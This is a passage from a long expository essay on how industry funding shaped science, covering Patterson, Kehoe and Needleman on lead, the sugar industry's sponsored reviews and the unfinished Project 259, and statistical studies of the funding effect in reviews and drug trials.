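The other was an estimate of how much lead people would absorb without industry. Patterson could not measure this directly, so he inferred it from the abundance of chemically related metals, such as calcium and barium, in the human body and in the environment.

| Source | Natural absorption (micrograms a day) | Absorption of an American city dweller in the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
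| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 |

Together these sources gave a city dweller about 30 times the natural amount of lead, and a smoker took in another 10 micrograms a day from tobacco. Patterson estimated that the average body contained about 100 times the natural level. Later blood tests had put the Mexican villagers at about 0.02 milligrams per 100 grams, in the lower third of the American range but perhaps 80 times the level Patterson's estimate implies for people before industry. Kehoe had compared heavily exposed people with slightly less exposed people, and had taken the small difference as a sign that modern exposure was harmless.

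Patterson also wanted scientists to call the lead levels they usually found "typical" instead of "normal", because "normal" encouraged people to assume that common levels were natural and therefore safe.

Patterson's 1965 paper had weaknesses. He inferred natural lead levels from other metals, and even if his estimates were right, they showed contamination but not illness. He argued that poisoning was the extreme end of a continuous range of responses, so people with lead levels below Kehoe's threshold were probably suffering harm that doctors couldn't detect. This was plausible, but he had little direct evidence at the time.

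Kehoe was one of the journal's reviewers for the paper. He called Patterson's inferences "remarkably naive" but recommended publication so that Patterson would display his own faults. His recommendation shows that the industry's dominance did not depend on blocking papers. Kehoe seems to have been sincerely confident that other experts would agree with him.

### What happened to Patterson

Patterson later told Needleman that a group from Ethyl visited him after the paper came out and tried to buy his support with research money. He told them that scientists would one day put them out of business. Afterwards the Public Health Service did not renew his long-standing contract, nor did the American Petroleum Institute, and some of Caltech's trustees tried to have him dismissed. This account comes from a letter he wrote in 1992, nearly thirty years later. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't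 prove that the industry caused each of these setbacks.

In June 1966 Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart before a Senate subcommittee on air and water pollution. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the war even though traffic had grown. According to Needleman, the early samples had come disproportionately from industrial sites, which alone could have produced the fall. Patterson cited figures from a separate national network that showed lead in the same city rising. Without that network, the senators would have had no way to check Kehoe's claim.

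In 1970 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a study of airborne lead from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's staff left Patterson off the committee, along with other prominent scientists who were alarmed about lead. Kehoe became a consultant, and employees of DuPont and Ethyl helped draft the report. The Academy said it chose people for their expertise, wherever they worked. After forty years of industry funding, a large share of the experts worked for the industry or depended on its money, which illustrates how hard it is to escape a near-monopoly on data. The 1972 report found no conclusive evidence that low levels of lead in the air raised the level in people's blood.

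Patterson did serve on a second Academy committee, which reported in 1980. He thought the majority was too timid and got a full chapter of dissent into the report.

### Needleman's study of children's teeth

The missing evidence was about harm below Kehoe's threshold. According to PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead*, researchers once regarded lead poisoning as a short-term problem that doctors could easily treat. Needleman, then a paediatrician and psychiatrist in Boston, suspected that lead did lasting damage to children who never seemed ill. Blood tests could not settle this, since they mostly reflect recent exposure. Teeth store lead for years, and young children lose their baby teeth naturally.

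*Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children* (Needleman, Gunnoe and colleagues, 1979) compared 58 children who had high levels of lead in their dentine, the hard tissue beneath tooth enamel, with 100 who had low levels. None had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. According to the public health blog The Pump Handle, the high group had at least 27 parts per million and the low group less than 5.1.

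The high-lead children scored between four and five points lower on average on a standard intelligence test, and did worse on measures of attention and speech processing. Needleman and colleagues reported that none of the 39 other variables they considered explained the differences. Teachers also rated the behaviour of a much larger group of children whose teeth the researchers had analysed, and gave poorer ratings to those with more lead.

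A drop of a few points would be hard to notice in one child, but across a whole population it would greatly increase the number of children with very low scores. It would also mean that the old definition of lead poisoning had missed most of the harm.

### The misconduct charges

In 1991, the psychologists Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. They had examined some of his data while preparing to testify for companies in a lawsuit over lead pollution in Utah, in which Needleman was to testify for the government. Ernhart had also received research money from the lead industry. *On Being a Whistleblower* (Ernhart, Scarr and Geneson, 1993), which they wrote with a lawyer, presented the complaint as a duty because Needleman's 1979 study had so much influence on public policy. By contrast, a profile of Needleman in the 2008 article *The Case of Deborah Rice*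 described him as a veteran of the industry's "smear tactics".

The critics' ties don't determine whether their criticisms were right, and some of the criticisms had merit. Needleman had excluded many eligible children, and his paper did not describe the exclusions accurately. His main analysis did not adjust for the children's ages, although children a few months apart can perform differently on some tests. The critics also said that he had tried several statistical models and favoured those that showed an effect. For the intelligence tests, he compared only the children with the highest and lowest lead levels, which can't show where harm begins. Parents who live with more lead also tend to differ in other ways, and a researcher can adjust for those differences only as well as he can measure them.

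The University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman had moved, began an inquiry. Its first panel found no fabrication of data but did not rule out that he had deliberately misrepresented his methods. After open hearings in 1992, a second board cleared him of misconduct. The federal Office of Research Integrity also reviewed the case and concluded in 1994 that the paper contained errors that did not amount to misconduct. Needleman published a correction that year. The argument was bitter on both sides, and in *Of whistleblowers, investigators, and judges* his critics accused him of answering the investigations with sarcasm and innuendo.

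Reanalysis mattered more than the verdicts. When Needleman and the EPA reanalyzed his data in the 1980s, adjusting for age, the children with more lead still scored lower. Other researchers avoided the question of his exclusions by following new groups of children from infancy. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven such studies, covering 1,333 children, and found that intelligence scores fell as blood lead rose, even at levels far below Kehoe's threshold. Needleman's critics were right about some defects in his paper, but as far as anyone can now tell, those defects did not undermine its main conclusion.

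### Why the error lasted

Kehoe's rule had a reasonable argument behind it. Nobody can prove that a substance is perfectly safe, and a government that banned every product under suspicion would ban many useful ones. A lead industry representative made this point in 1975, adding that ignorance was a reason for more research but not for strict restrictions.

The rule required critics to produce proof, but the industry paid for most of the research that might have supplied it. Sales continued whether that research found no harm or left the question uncertain. Nriagu quotes the historian Alan Loeb, who observed that either outcome suited Ethyl while the public carried all the risk.

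Because the lead industry supplied most of the evidence, there were also few independent results to offset Kehoe's mistakes. The Kettering Laboratory used the same methods and comparison groups for decades. Kehoe's results agreed with one another partly for that reason, and he took their agreement as confirmation. The man who corrected him had trained in another field, had his own instruments and had not needed the lead industry's money to start.

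Data was only part of the explanation. *Round and Round It Goes* notes that by 1934 nine countries had banned or restricted leaded paint, on evidence that was also available to American officials. The car and oil industries had great political influence, and leaded petrol spread to countries where Kehoe had no authority. Still, by Nriagu's figures, the United States accounted for roughly three-quarters of the lead added to petrol worldwide in the early 1970s.

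The burden of proof shifted in the 1970s. The EPA ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, and Ethyl sued. In 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm. The average blood lead level of American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021.

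## Sugar: funded reviews, an unpublished animal study and a dispute among historians

Sugar producers founded the Sugar Research Foundation in New York in 1943, eleven years before the cigarette companies set up their own research committee. According to *Private Interests and the Start of Fluoride-Supplemented High-Carbohydrate Nutritional Guidelines* (2022), the foundation funded research "to protect the existing markets for sugar and to produce new ones".

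Historians have far fewer internal documents from the sugar industry than from the cigarette companies. In 2010 Cristin Kearns, a dentist by training, found 319 documents (1,551 pages) about the Sugar Research Foundation among the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who had sat on its scientific advisory board. According to Pacific Standard's *Big Tobacco vs. Big Sugar*, it isn't clear whether sugar executives knew more about sugar's effects on health than the public did. That makes it harder to compare what they knew with what they said, the method that worked best against the cigarette companies. Kearns and her colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) have reconstructed three episodes from these and other records, and two historians have challenged their account of the first.

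### The 1967 review

In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists had two rival dietary explanations for the rise in heart disease. The British nutritionist John Yudkin blamed sugar. Ancel Keys blamed saturated fat and cholesterol, as did Fredrick Stare and Mark Hegsted at Harvard.

In July 1965, just after the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published articles linking sucrose (table sugar) to heart disease, the foundation's vice president of research, John Hickson, asked Hegsted for help. Hickson had already recruited Stare, who chaired Harvard's nutrition department, to the foundation's advisory board. According to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, Hickson agreed to pay Hegsted and a colleague, Robert McGandy, $6,500 (about $48,000 in 2016 money) to review "the several papers which find some special metabolic peril in sucrose". Hegsted asked him for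 the papers, and Hickson sent at least five that threatened the industry.

McGandy, Hegsted and Stare published the review in two parts in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. It blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease and played down the role of sugar. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016) report in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* that the foundation set the review's objective, contributed articles and received drafts. The published review did not disclose the foundation's involvement.

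Kearns and her co-authors' main criticism of the review itself is that it held the evidence against sugar to a stricter standard than the evidence against fat. Three kinds of study had implicated sugar: comparisons of populations, experiments (many of them on animals), and research on how sugar might do harm inside the body. The reviewers found limitations in each kind and gave it little weight. They argued that controlled feeding trials which measured blood cholesterol could settle what Americans should eat. This choice of measure favoured sugar, because sugar also raises triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood, and a trial that measured only cholesterol would miss that effect. *In defense of sugar* (2019), a study of the industry's later publicity, agrees that the reviewers stressed the uncertainty of the evidence on sugar and overstated the certainty of the evidence on saturated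 fat.

For example, the reviewers described experiments in which rats fed starch had lower cholesterol than rats fed sugar. An antibiotic raised cholesterol in the starch-fed rats but not in the sugar-fed ones, which suggested that gut bacteria were involved. The reviewers still concluded that animal studies had little value for judging whether sugar causes heart disease.

Each of these judgements has some merit. Rats are a poor guide to human heart disease, and in 1967 researchers had not yet established triglycerides as an independent risk factor. But critics say the reviewers didn't apply the same doubts to fat, so defenders of the review have to explain the difference in treatment, not just show that each doubt was reasonable.

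### Project 259

In 1965 Hickson wrote to Hegsted that the different effects of sugar and starch had "disturbed" him for some time, and that gut bacteria might explain them. In 1968 the foundation, which became the International Sugar Research Foundation that year, began paying W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham in England to investigate this in rodents, despite its reviewers' conclusions about animal research. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) describes this work, known as Project 259. Pover received $29,304 between June 1968 and September 1970.

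Pover used germ-free rats, which laboratories raise in sealed isolators so that they have no gut bacteria. If sugar raises triglycerides in ordinary rats but not in germ-free ones, bacteria are probably responsible.

In a preliminary experiment, the urine of rats fed sugar unexpectedly contained less of a substance that blocks the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than the urine of rats on a basic, starch-rich feed. Researchers had already linked high levels of that enzyme to bladder cancer. In a September 1969 report, the foundation described the result as one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference between rats fed sugar and rats fed starch.

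In August 1970 Pover reported that, in the main experiment, triglycerides had fallen sharply in the germ-free rats fed sugar. Their levels did not overlap with those of rats on the basic feed. The result did not yet prove that bacteria were responsible, partly because the comparison rats differed in both diet and bacteria. Pover still had to feed some rats starch. He also planned to expose the germ-free rats to bacteria and see whether sugar then raised their triglycerides, which would take about 18 weeks.

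Pover's funding ran out in September, when he still needed about 12 weeks to finish. On 10 September Hickson rated the foundation's projects for industry executives by how much useful information each had produced for the industry, and he rated the value of Project 259 as "nil". The foundation did not pay for the remaining weeks. Pover hoped to find money elsewhere, but Kearns and her co-authors could not find any published results.

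They think the foundation probably expected that ending the grant would stop the study from being finished and published. They acknowledge they don't know why no results appeared. Pover may have failed to find another sponsor in time, or finished the work and found the results unpublishable. The foundation may also have had innocent reasons to end the grant, since late equipment had stretched a 15-month project to 27 months and it was reorganising. But those reasons don't fit very well with stopping 12 weeks from the end, after its own representatives had called the early results "of particular interest".

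The cancer finding was further from proof than the publicity suggested. Pover had found a difference in a substance that blocks an enzyme other researchers had linked to cancer, but he had not reported that sugar gave rats tumours. Kearns and her co-authors argue that publication would still have brought scrutiny, because American law barred any food that caused cancer in animals from the list of foods generally recognised as safe. In October 1969 officials had removed cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, after rats developed bladder tumours. They are probably right about the scrutiny, but a ban on sugar seems unlikely. In UCSF's *Sugar Industry Suppressed Evidence of Health Risks of Sucrose* (2017), Kearns said that the industry "proved to itself" that calories from sugar and starch have different metabolic effects, which is a lot to claim from one incidental result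 and one unfinished experiment in rats.

Project 259 resembles biased production, but a finished study that a company buries can still be found later. When a sponsor stops paying early, there may never be a result to find. Without the foundation's internal reports, Project 259 would look like an ordinary grant that had ended.

### The National Caries Program

The industry could not plausibly deny that sugar causes tooth decay. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the foundation said in its 1950 annual report that it wanted to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". That goal became more urgent in 1966, when the director of the National Institute of Dental Research, the main American funder of dental science, told President Johnson that research could virtually eradicate tooth decay within a decade. Scientists at the institute had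 identified a bacterium, *Streptococcus mutans*, that uses sucrose to make the sticky material that holds it to teeth. The institute's advisers listed changes to diet as one of their three main areas of research.

Between 1967 and 1970 the foundation gave $12,000 to Project 269, a British attempt to develop a vaccine against tooth decay and an enzyme that would break up dental plaque. Chocolate and confectionery makers paid for most of the project. In 1968 a Montreal newspaper reported that the enzyme might one day be mixed with sugar and sprinkled on desserts. The reporter named the charity that had paid for the laboratory's monkey house, but not the sugar and chocolate companies funding the research.

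The foundation also tried to influence the institute directly. The foundation's new president, Philip Ross, had once run the institute's research grants section. In October 1969, the same month the institute's steering committee met to choose priorities for what became the National Caries Program, Ross convened his own panel on the subject. The panel included every member of the steering committee except Robert Fitzgerald, whose work had singled out sucrose as the most harmful sugar. Late that year the foundation sent the institute a report on research priorities.

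When the institute invited research proposals in 1971, it reused 78% of the foundation's report. That figure overstates the industry's influence because it measures how much of the industry's text survived. Of the 274 lines that set out the institute's priorities, 110 (40%) came from the industry report, about a third of those word for word. That is still a lot of text for a government agency to take from the industry whose product causes the disease.

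The institute left out a standard test for ranking foods by how much decay they cause. At a conference in March 1970, nobody had argued against developing one. Basil Bibby, who sat on both the steering committee and the industry's panel, later complained that the institute had approved only one or two small grants for the subject, compared with hundreds of generous grants for more prestigious work. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed restricting advertisements to children for foods that cause decay. The proposal failed mainly because of industry lobbying, but the lack of an accepted test also counted against it.

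It is less clear that the industry changed anyone's mind. In September 1969, before the foundation had submitted its report, the institute's scientific director told a foundation symposium that eliminating sucrose would eliminate the problem but was not practical as a public health measure. The steering committee had also identified its main priorities by October. The officials may have copied the industry's wording because they already agreed with it. Kearns and her co-authors say they don't know why the institute took this view and could not interview the people involved.

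The programme had mixed results. Enzyme mouth rinses and phosphates added to food failed in human trials. The foundation had some warning, because in June 1969 a dental professor it had invited to speak was sceptical about both the enzyme and the vaccine. Fluoride treatments and protective sealants did work. By 1980 dental disease in American children had fallen by more than 30% from the early 1970s, although 64% still had some decay. The programme is a good example of industrial distraction, as is Coca-Cola's later funding of research on exercise. Many children benefited from research that the sugar industry was happy to encourage, but as a result scientists did little work on which foods to avoid.

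### Was there a sugar conspiracy?

The 1967 review attracted by far the most attention. The historians Johns and Oppenheimer argued in *Was there ever really a “sugar conspiracy”?* (*Science*, February 2018) that the documents did not support the popular story that the sugar industry bribed scientists and sent American dietary policy in the wrong direction. They did not defend the industry, and they accepted that it might have had some influence on nutrition research at Harvard.

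They first dispute the order of events. With money from the dairy industry, the Harvard group had just completed a large feeding study, which found that saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The findings dismayed the dairy industry, and the sugar industry, which learned of them later, paid the same scientists to review the literature and develop their ideas, according to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), a summary from Oppenheimer's university. Hegsted and his colleagues had therefore reached their conclusion before Hickson paid them, and it went against an earlier sponsor's interests.

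Their view was also the prevailing one. The American Heart Association had already advised Americans to eat less saturated fat, while the case against sugar had much less evidence and expert support. Frank Sacks, a Harvard nutrition researcher, told The Harvard Crimson that Yudkin was well regarded but "didn't have enough data to influence the field". Sacks was defending his own university, but Johns and Oppenheimer, who work elsewhere, reached much the same conclusion.

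Johns and Oppenheimer add that food companies routinely paid for nutrition research in the 1960s and that journals did not require authors to disclose it. Companies funded supporters of both theories, and the National Dairy Council paid for key studies behind the fat hypothesis. In his book against sugar, Yudkin thanked food and drug companies for their "constant generous support", according to *How the food industry responds to “health food faddists”*, a page from a nutrition website. Someone who searched only the dairy or egg industry's files might conclude that industry had conspired to shift blame from fat to sugar.

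Finally, Johns and Oppenheimer argue that Kearns and her colleagues projected the history of tobacco onto a real scientific disagreement. By 1962 scientists at R.J. Reynolds were calling the evidence against smoking overwhelming, which nobody could have said about the evidence on sugar and heart disease. They also think such stories do harm in the present, because they make old ideas look illegitimate and so give "spurious cover" for changes in policy. The stories may also lead people to expect that the right kind of science would spare them from making policy on incomplete evidence.

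### The reply

In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, a 2018 letter, Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz replied that their critics had relied on press releases and news stories instead of the papers themselves. The 2016 paper had argued that the reviewers used a double standard, and they said Hegsted's willingness to displease the meat and dairy industries did not change that. They said the customs of the 1960s did not change it either, because scientists have always had a duty to apply objective criteria when they evaluate evidence. They also denied having concluded that the review changed the course of dietary science. They said they had claimed only that it suggested, together with other evidence, that the industry might have a long history of influence.

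Johns and Oppenheimer replied in the same issue by quoting their opponents' interviews. Kearns had said on American public radio that the review was "very influential", and told WFSU's listeners (2016) that it "served to shift us off of that path" of investigating sugar. Glantz had told the *New York Times* that the industry was "able to derail the discussion about sugar for decades". The 2016 paper doesn't establish these effects, and Johns and Oppenheimer are right that researchers remain responsible for what they tell journalists.

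The two sides disagree less about the review itself than their tone suggests. Johns and Oppenheimer say they would expect the reviewers' beliefs to have shaped it, since reviews at the time typically mixed published findings with expert opinion. They point out that researchers later developed systematic reviews, which follow fixed rules for finding and judging studies, to reduce this problem. The reviewers' beliefs could therefore have produced a double standard without a bribe, though this does not rule out a bribe.

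### What it means if the reviewers were sincere

Hegsted seems unlikely to have been corrupted. According to The Verge's *Inside the fight over the sugar conspiracy*, he was the main editor of the 1977 *Dietary Goals for the United States*, which advised Americans to cut their sugar intake by 40%. He later lost a government job after his advice on fat angered the beef industry.

Stare later advised Amstar, then the largest American sugar manufacturer, on how to answer attacks on sugar. *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025), a more polemical history, reports that both he and Keys had received undisclosed sugar industry money since 1944. If so, the industry was funding some of the researchers who blamed fat long before 1965, and the claim that its money came after they had formed their views fits Hegsted much better than Stare. Even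 then, Stare may have believed everything he signed.

Hickson needed only to find a respected scientist whose recent results suited the industry and pay him to write about sugar. If Hickson had bought Hegsted's opinion, the remedy would be to expose the payment and disregard the review. Hegsted's sincerity makes the problem harder, because an investigation of his integrity would have cleared him, and his record of displeasing sponsors would have made the review more persuasive. Choosing scientists this way is industrial selection, as with the heartbeat drugs, and a later section covers the formal account of it.

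Johns and Oppenheimer say that Kearns and her colleagues have no evidence that the review would have been different without the sugar money. That may be true of its conclusions, but without the money Hegsted might not have reviewed these papers in 1965, or at all. Yudkin could have reviewed the same papers and reached the opposite conclusion, but the foundation had no reason to pay him.

Selection also doesn't explain why the foundation set the review's objective, supplied papers and saw drafts. An honest scientist can still be influenced by a sponsor who decides which papers deserve an answer.

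### How much the money changed

Nobody knows how much the payments changed the course of nutrition science. By the 1980s most experts blamed fat rather than sugar, and Kearns points out that American dietary guidelines did not make a strong statement about limiting sugar until 2015. The industry's campaign could explain this, but so could stronger evidence for the fat theory in the 1960s.

The 1967 review may well have had a fairly small effect. The foundation was paying people who already held the dominant view. The makers of heart drugs could turn a minority method into the standard one, while the sugar industry was adding one article in support of a position that the American Heart Association already held. Walter Willett, who later chaired the Harvard nutrition department, told The Verge that the sugar industry was not the main force behind the low-fat push, which he said came mostly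 from well-intentioned people who did not pay attention to the data.

The foundation may have had more effect by discouraging research, as it possibly did with Project 259 and the missing food test, but this is even harder to measure because nobody can count the sugar studies that scientists would have done with other sponsors. The length of any delay is also uncertain, because scientists still dispute how much harm sugar does beyond its calories, whereas the harm from cigarettes is settled. The Sugar Association, the industry's trade body, maintains that sugar "does not have a unique role in heart disease", according to Science News' *Sugar industry sought to sugarcoat causes of heart disease*.

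## Comparisons of sponsored and independent studies

Historians have company files for only a few industries, and even the tobacco files are poor evidence of what a campaign achieved. Researchers can instead compare published studies that a company paid for with the rest. The company-funded studies usually reach different conclusions, and researchers call this link between funding and conclusions the *funding effect*.

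### How the comparisons work

To measure the funding effect, a researcher chooses a question that many people have studied, such as whether a drug works, gathers all the studies of it she can find, and records who paid for each one. Then she, or preferably someone who doesn't know who paid, classifies each conclusion as favourable or unfavourable to the sponsor's product. Finally, she checks whether something other than funding could explain any difference. Sponsored studies may be less careful or ask a slightly different question, so she adjusts statistically for quality and topic, or compares only similar studies.

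Comparisons usually summarise the result with a risk ratio or an odds ratio. The *risk ratio* is the share of sponsored studies with a favourable conclusion divided by the same share among independent studies. The *odds ratio* compares the odds instead, meaning the number of favourable studies for each unfavourable one. Both equal 1 when funding makes no difference. When favourable conclusions are common, the odds ratio can be much larger than the risk ratio, so it is easy to misread.

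### Reviews of second-hand smoke and sweet drinks

One of the largest funding effects on record concerns second-hand smoke. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

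Reviewers with industry ties were seven times as likely to find no harm. The odds ratio was about 94, and 88 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, none of which predicted the conclusion. Because there were so few reviews, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 477, but even 16 would be a very strong association.

Reviews are a useful test of sponsor influence because reviewers don't collect data. In a drug trial, a company might get better results because it has a better drug. But these reviewers could all read much the same studies, so the difference in their conclusions must have come from which studies they included or how they judged them.

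These figures don't show whether the money changed reviewers' opinions or went to people who already doubted the evidence. They also don't show what the companies intended. For second-hand smoke, the evidence of intent comes from the companies' internal documents.

Research on sugary drinks follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo et al., 2013) compared 18 conclusions from 17 systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain. Ten of the 12 conclusions from reviewers with no declared conflict of interest linked the drinks to weight gain, while five of the six from reviewers with food industry ties found the evidence insufficient. Conclusions from reviewers with industry ties were thus five times as likely not to report a link, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 19 times.

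*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compares reviews of artificially sweetened drinks. Three of the four sponsored by sweetener makers had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 others. The risk ratio is about 17, but it is based on only four sponsored reviews, and leaving out the reviews that didn't disclose their funding reduced it to 7.5. On a standard checklist, 20 of the 23 other reviews had a high risk of bias, as did three of the four sponsored ones, so the other reviews were not noticeably more careful.

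### Drug trials

The largest comparison covers drugs and medical devices. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, including Bero, updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that had each compared sponsored and independent studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

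Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half the independent trials of a drug favoured it, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The effect is much weaker than the one Barnes and Bero found, probably because a reviewer has more room for judgement than someone reporting the result of a trial.

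Lundh and colleagues could combine only four papers on side effects, and described the results of sponsored and independent trials as similar. But the plausible range for the ratio between them was 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored trials could have been anywhere from a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report favourable safety results. This is not evidence that funding makes no difference to how trials report harm.

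The review's search for papers ended in 2015. The blog Absolutely Maybe also points out that the review doesn't define sponsorship precisely or separate it by amount or type. It may therefore have grouped companies that only donated pills with companies that designed the trial and analysed the data.

Lundh and colleagues counted how often sponsored trials came out favourably, not how much they exaggerated. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, tried to measure the exaggeration. They used 264 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of several trials of one question) containing 2,725 trials, which let them compare fairly similar trials. They calculated a ratio of odds ratios, which falls below 1 if commercially funded trials report larger benefits. The ratio was 0.95, with a plausible range of 0.85 to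 1.06, so they could not rule out no difference.

They had planned in advance to separate studies that classified trials only by who paid from studies that classified them by whether the funder could have influenced the trial. Classifying by payment alone gave a ratio of 1.06, which is no sign of exaggeration. For trials with a high risk of funder influence, the ratio was 0.88, meaning these trials exaggerated the benefit by about 12% on average. Because this contradicted earlier research, they asked for confirmation.

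A larger project by some of the same researchers may provide it. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes COMFIT, a database of 4,936 trials. The preliminary ratio is 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), but it comes from one component study with about a fifth of the trials. More than a third of the trials in the database have no reported funding source.

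A 10% exaggeration, though small, may partly explain why sponsored trials come out favourably so much more often, because a trial's verdict often depends on whether its result passes a statistical threshold, and a small shift can move it past that threshold. Lundh and colleagues also combined comparisons of trials that differed in more than their funding, so some of the gap they found probably arose because sponsored and independent trials were designed to answer different questions.

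### Why sound trials can still favour the sponsor

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and independent trials in how well they assigned patients at random, kept the assignments hidden, followed patients up or reported their planned outcomes. Sponsored trials did better at *blinding*, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment.

Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024), in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*, find this unsurprising, since companies have more money than universities, hire specialist contractors to supervise each hospital, and know that regulators will inspect the work. Bero was more concerned, telling Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect these "subtle but systematic biases".

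The standard checks assess whether a trial answered its question reliably, but not whether the question was fair. For example, when doctors already have an effective drug, a company can run a flawless trial of its new drug against a placebo and correctly show that the new drug is better than a placebo. That result tells doctors very little about which of the two drugs to prescribe.

Lima and colleagues discuss a survey by Hughes and others of trials in three leading medical journals. In the survey, industry-funded trials were more likely to compare the drug with a placebo and to use a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. The heartbeat readings that misled cardiologists were a surrogate for survival. Companies can also combine outcomes of very different importance into one score, making an improvement in a minor symptom look like a reduction in serious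 illness.

Unpublished results are another cause. The best evidence for this comes from *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), which compared psychiatric drug trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. A drug looked substantially more effective when its maker funded the trial. ScienceBlog gives the example of the antidepressants Prozac and Effexor, the second of which Wyeth made. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three others.

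Adjusting for dose, trial length and the patients' age and initial symptoms made little difference to Oostrom's result, but accounting for publication made more. One would expect this from biased production, in which only the favourable trials are released. Kush Dhody, president of a research contractor, cautions in Drug Discovery News that the pattern may not hold for other kinds of drug and that Oostrom's study doesn't fully capture how many trials went unpublished.

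Regulators sometimes know about trials that were not published. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical testing, calls checking the published record against American regulators' files an important innovation. In one of the first studies to do this, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues traced 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The regulators considered 38 of them, about half, to be positive. Among the published trials, 94% appeared positive, because 22 unfavourable trials had not been published and 11 others had been published in a form that made them look successful.

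Researchers who withhold results don't always admit it, perhaps even to themselves. The James Lind Library describes a comparison of 274 Danish trial plans with the later reports. The trial investigators denied suppressing data despite clear evidence that they had.

In sponsored studies, the conclusions also matched the results less often than in independent ones, with a risk ratio of 0.83, according to the Cochrane review. For example, a company may test whether its drug is better than a rival's, find no significant difference, and announce that the two are equally good. Readers can protect themselves from this by ignoring the discussion and reading the results, as Lima and colleagues recommend, but this doesn't help with unpublished trials.

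A company can also influence the outcome by choosing the researcher, as in industrial selection. In drug trials it may not need to, because its own staff do much of the work. Offord's *Industry Partners Extensively Involved in Trials They Fund* describes a Danish-led study of industry-funded trials in leading journals. The study found that company employees helped design, run and report most of the trials, and that academics often took no part in analysing the data.

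All these mechanisms can operate at once, and nobody can tell from an overall risk ratio how much each contributed.

### Which questions get studied

Rao (2021), in *Industry-Funded Research and Bias in Food Science*, asked whether companies also choose research topics that are likely to produce favorable results, a question not covered by the comparisons so far. She studied whole grains, a healthy food, because earlier research had concentrated on products such as sugary drinks. She paid online workers to rate the health findings in 2,734 abstracts as positive, neutral, negative or unrelated, with five workers rating each abstract.

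She found little sign that companies chose topics where the results were favourable. Within a topic, however, industry-funded papers were 4.1% more positive than the others, and for corn, rice and wheat the difference was 8% to 9%. The industry-funded papers didn't seem to be lower quality. Their abstracts mentioned randomised designs more often, and other researchers cited them slightly more.

Rao also compared papers that the same researcher had written on the same topic with and without industry money, and the funded papers were still more positive. This suggests that the choice of researcher doesn't explain the whole difference, although a researcher may address different questions in funded and unfunded papers on one topic. A more serious limitation is that the workers rated abstracts, where scientists choose what to emphasise, so Rao may have measured the tone of the papers more than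 their results.

She could only compare topics that somebody had studied. Alice Fabbri and colleagues (2018) looked more broadly in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without combining the results into one number. Nineteen of the 36 studies they found compared the topics of sponsored and independent research, and showed that companies favour work on products and processes they can sell. Another seven used internal documents to show how companies had steered whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and political positions. The remaining ten covered researchers' own views, and found that they were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

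Rao is probably right, and so are Fabbri and colleagues. A cereal company may show no preference for oat topics likely to make oats look good, but still fund many studies of oats and none on whether people would do better to eat something else. This kind of influence is hard to find by comparing conclusions, because every study may be accurate.

### The case for industry funding

Sponsored trials might succeed more often because the drugs they test are better. Companies have good reason to spend money on products that already look promising, and early tests weed out many failures before large trials begin. This could account for some of Lundh and colleagues' result, but not for Oostrom's, since she compared trials of the same drugs.

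Much of this research would also not exist without the companies. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* summarises a study in which 68% of 600 highly cited recent trials had industry funding. The researchers found that sponsored trials typically favoured the sponsor, but added that this doesn't necessarily prove bias.

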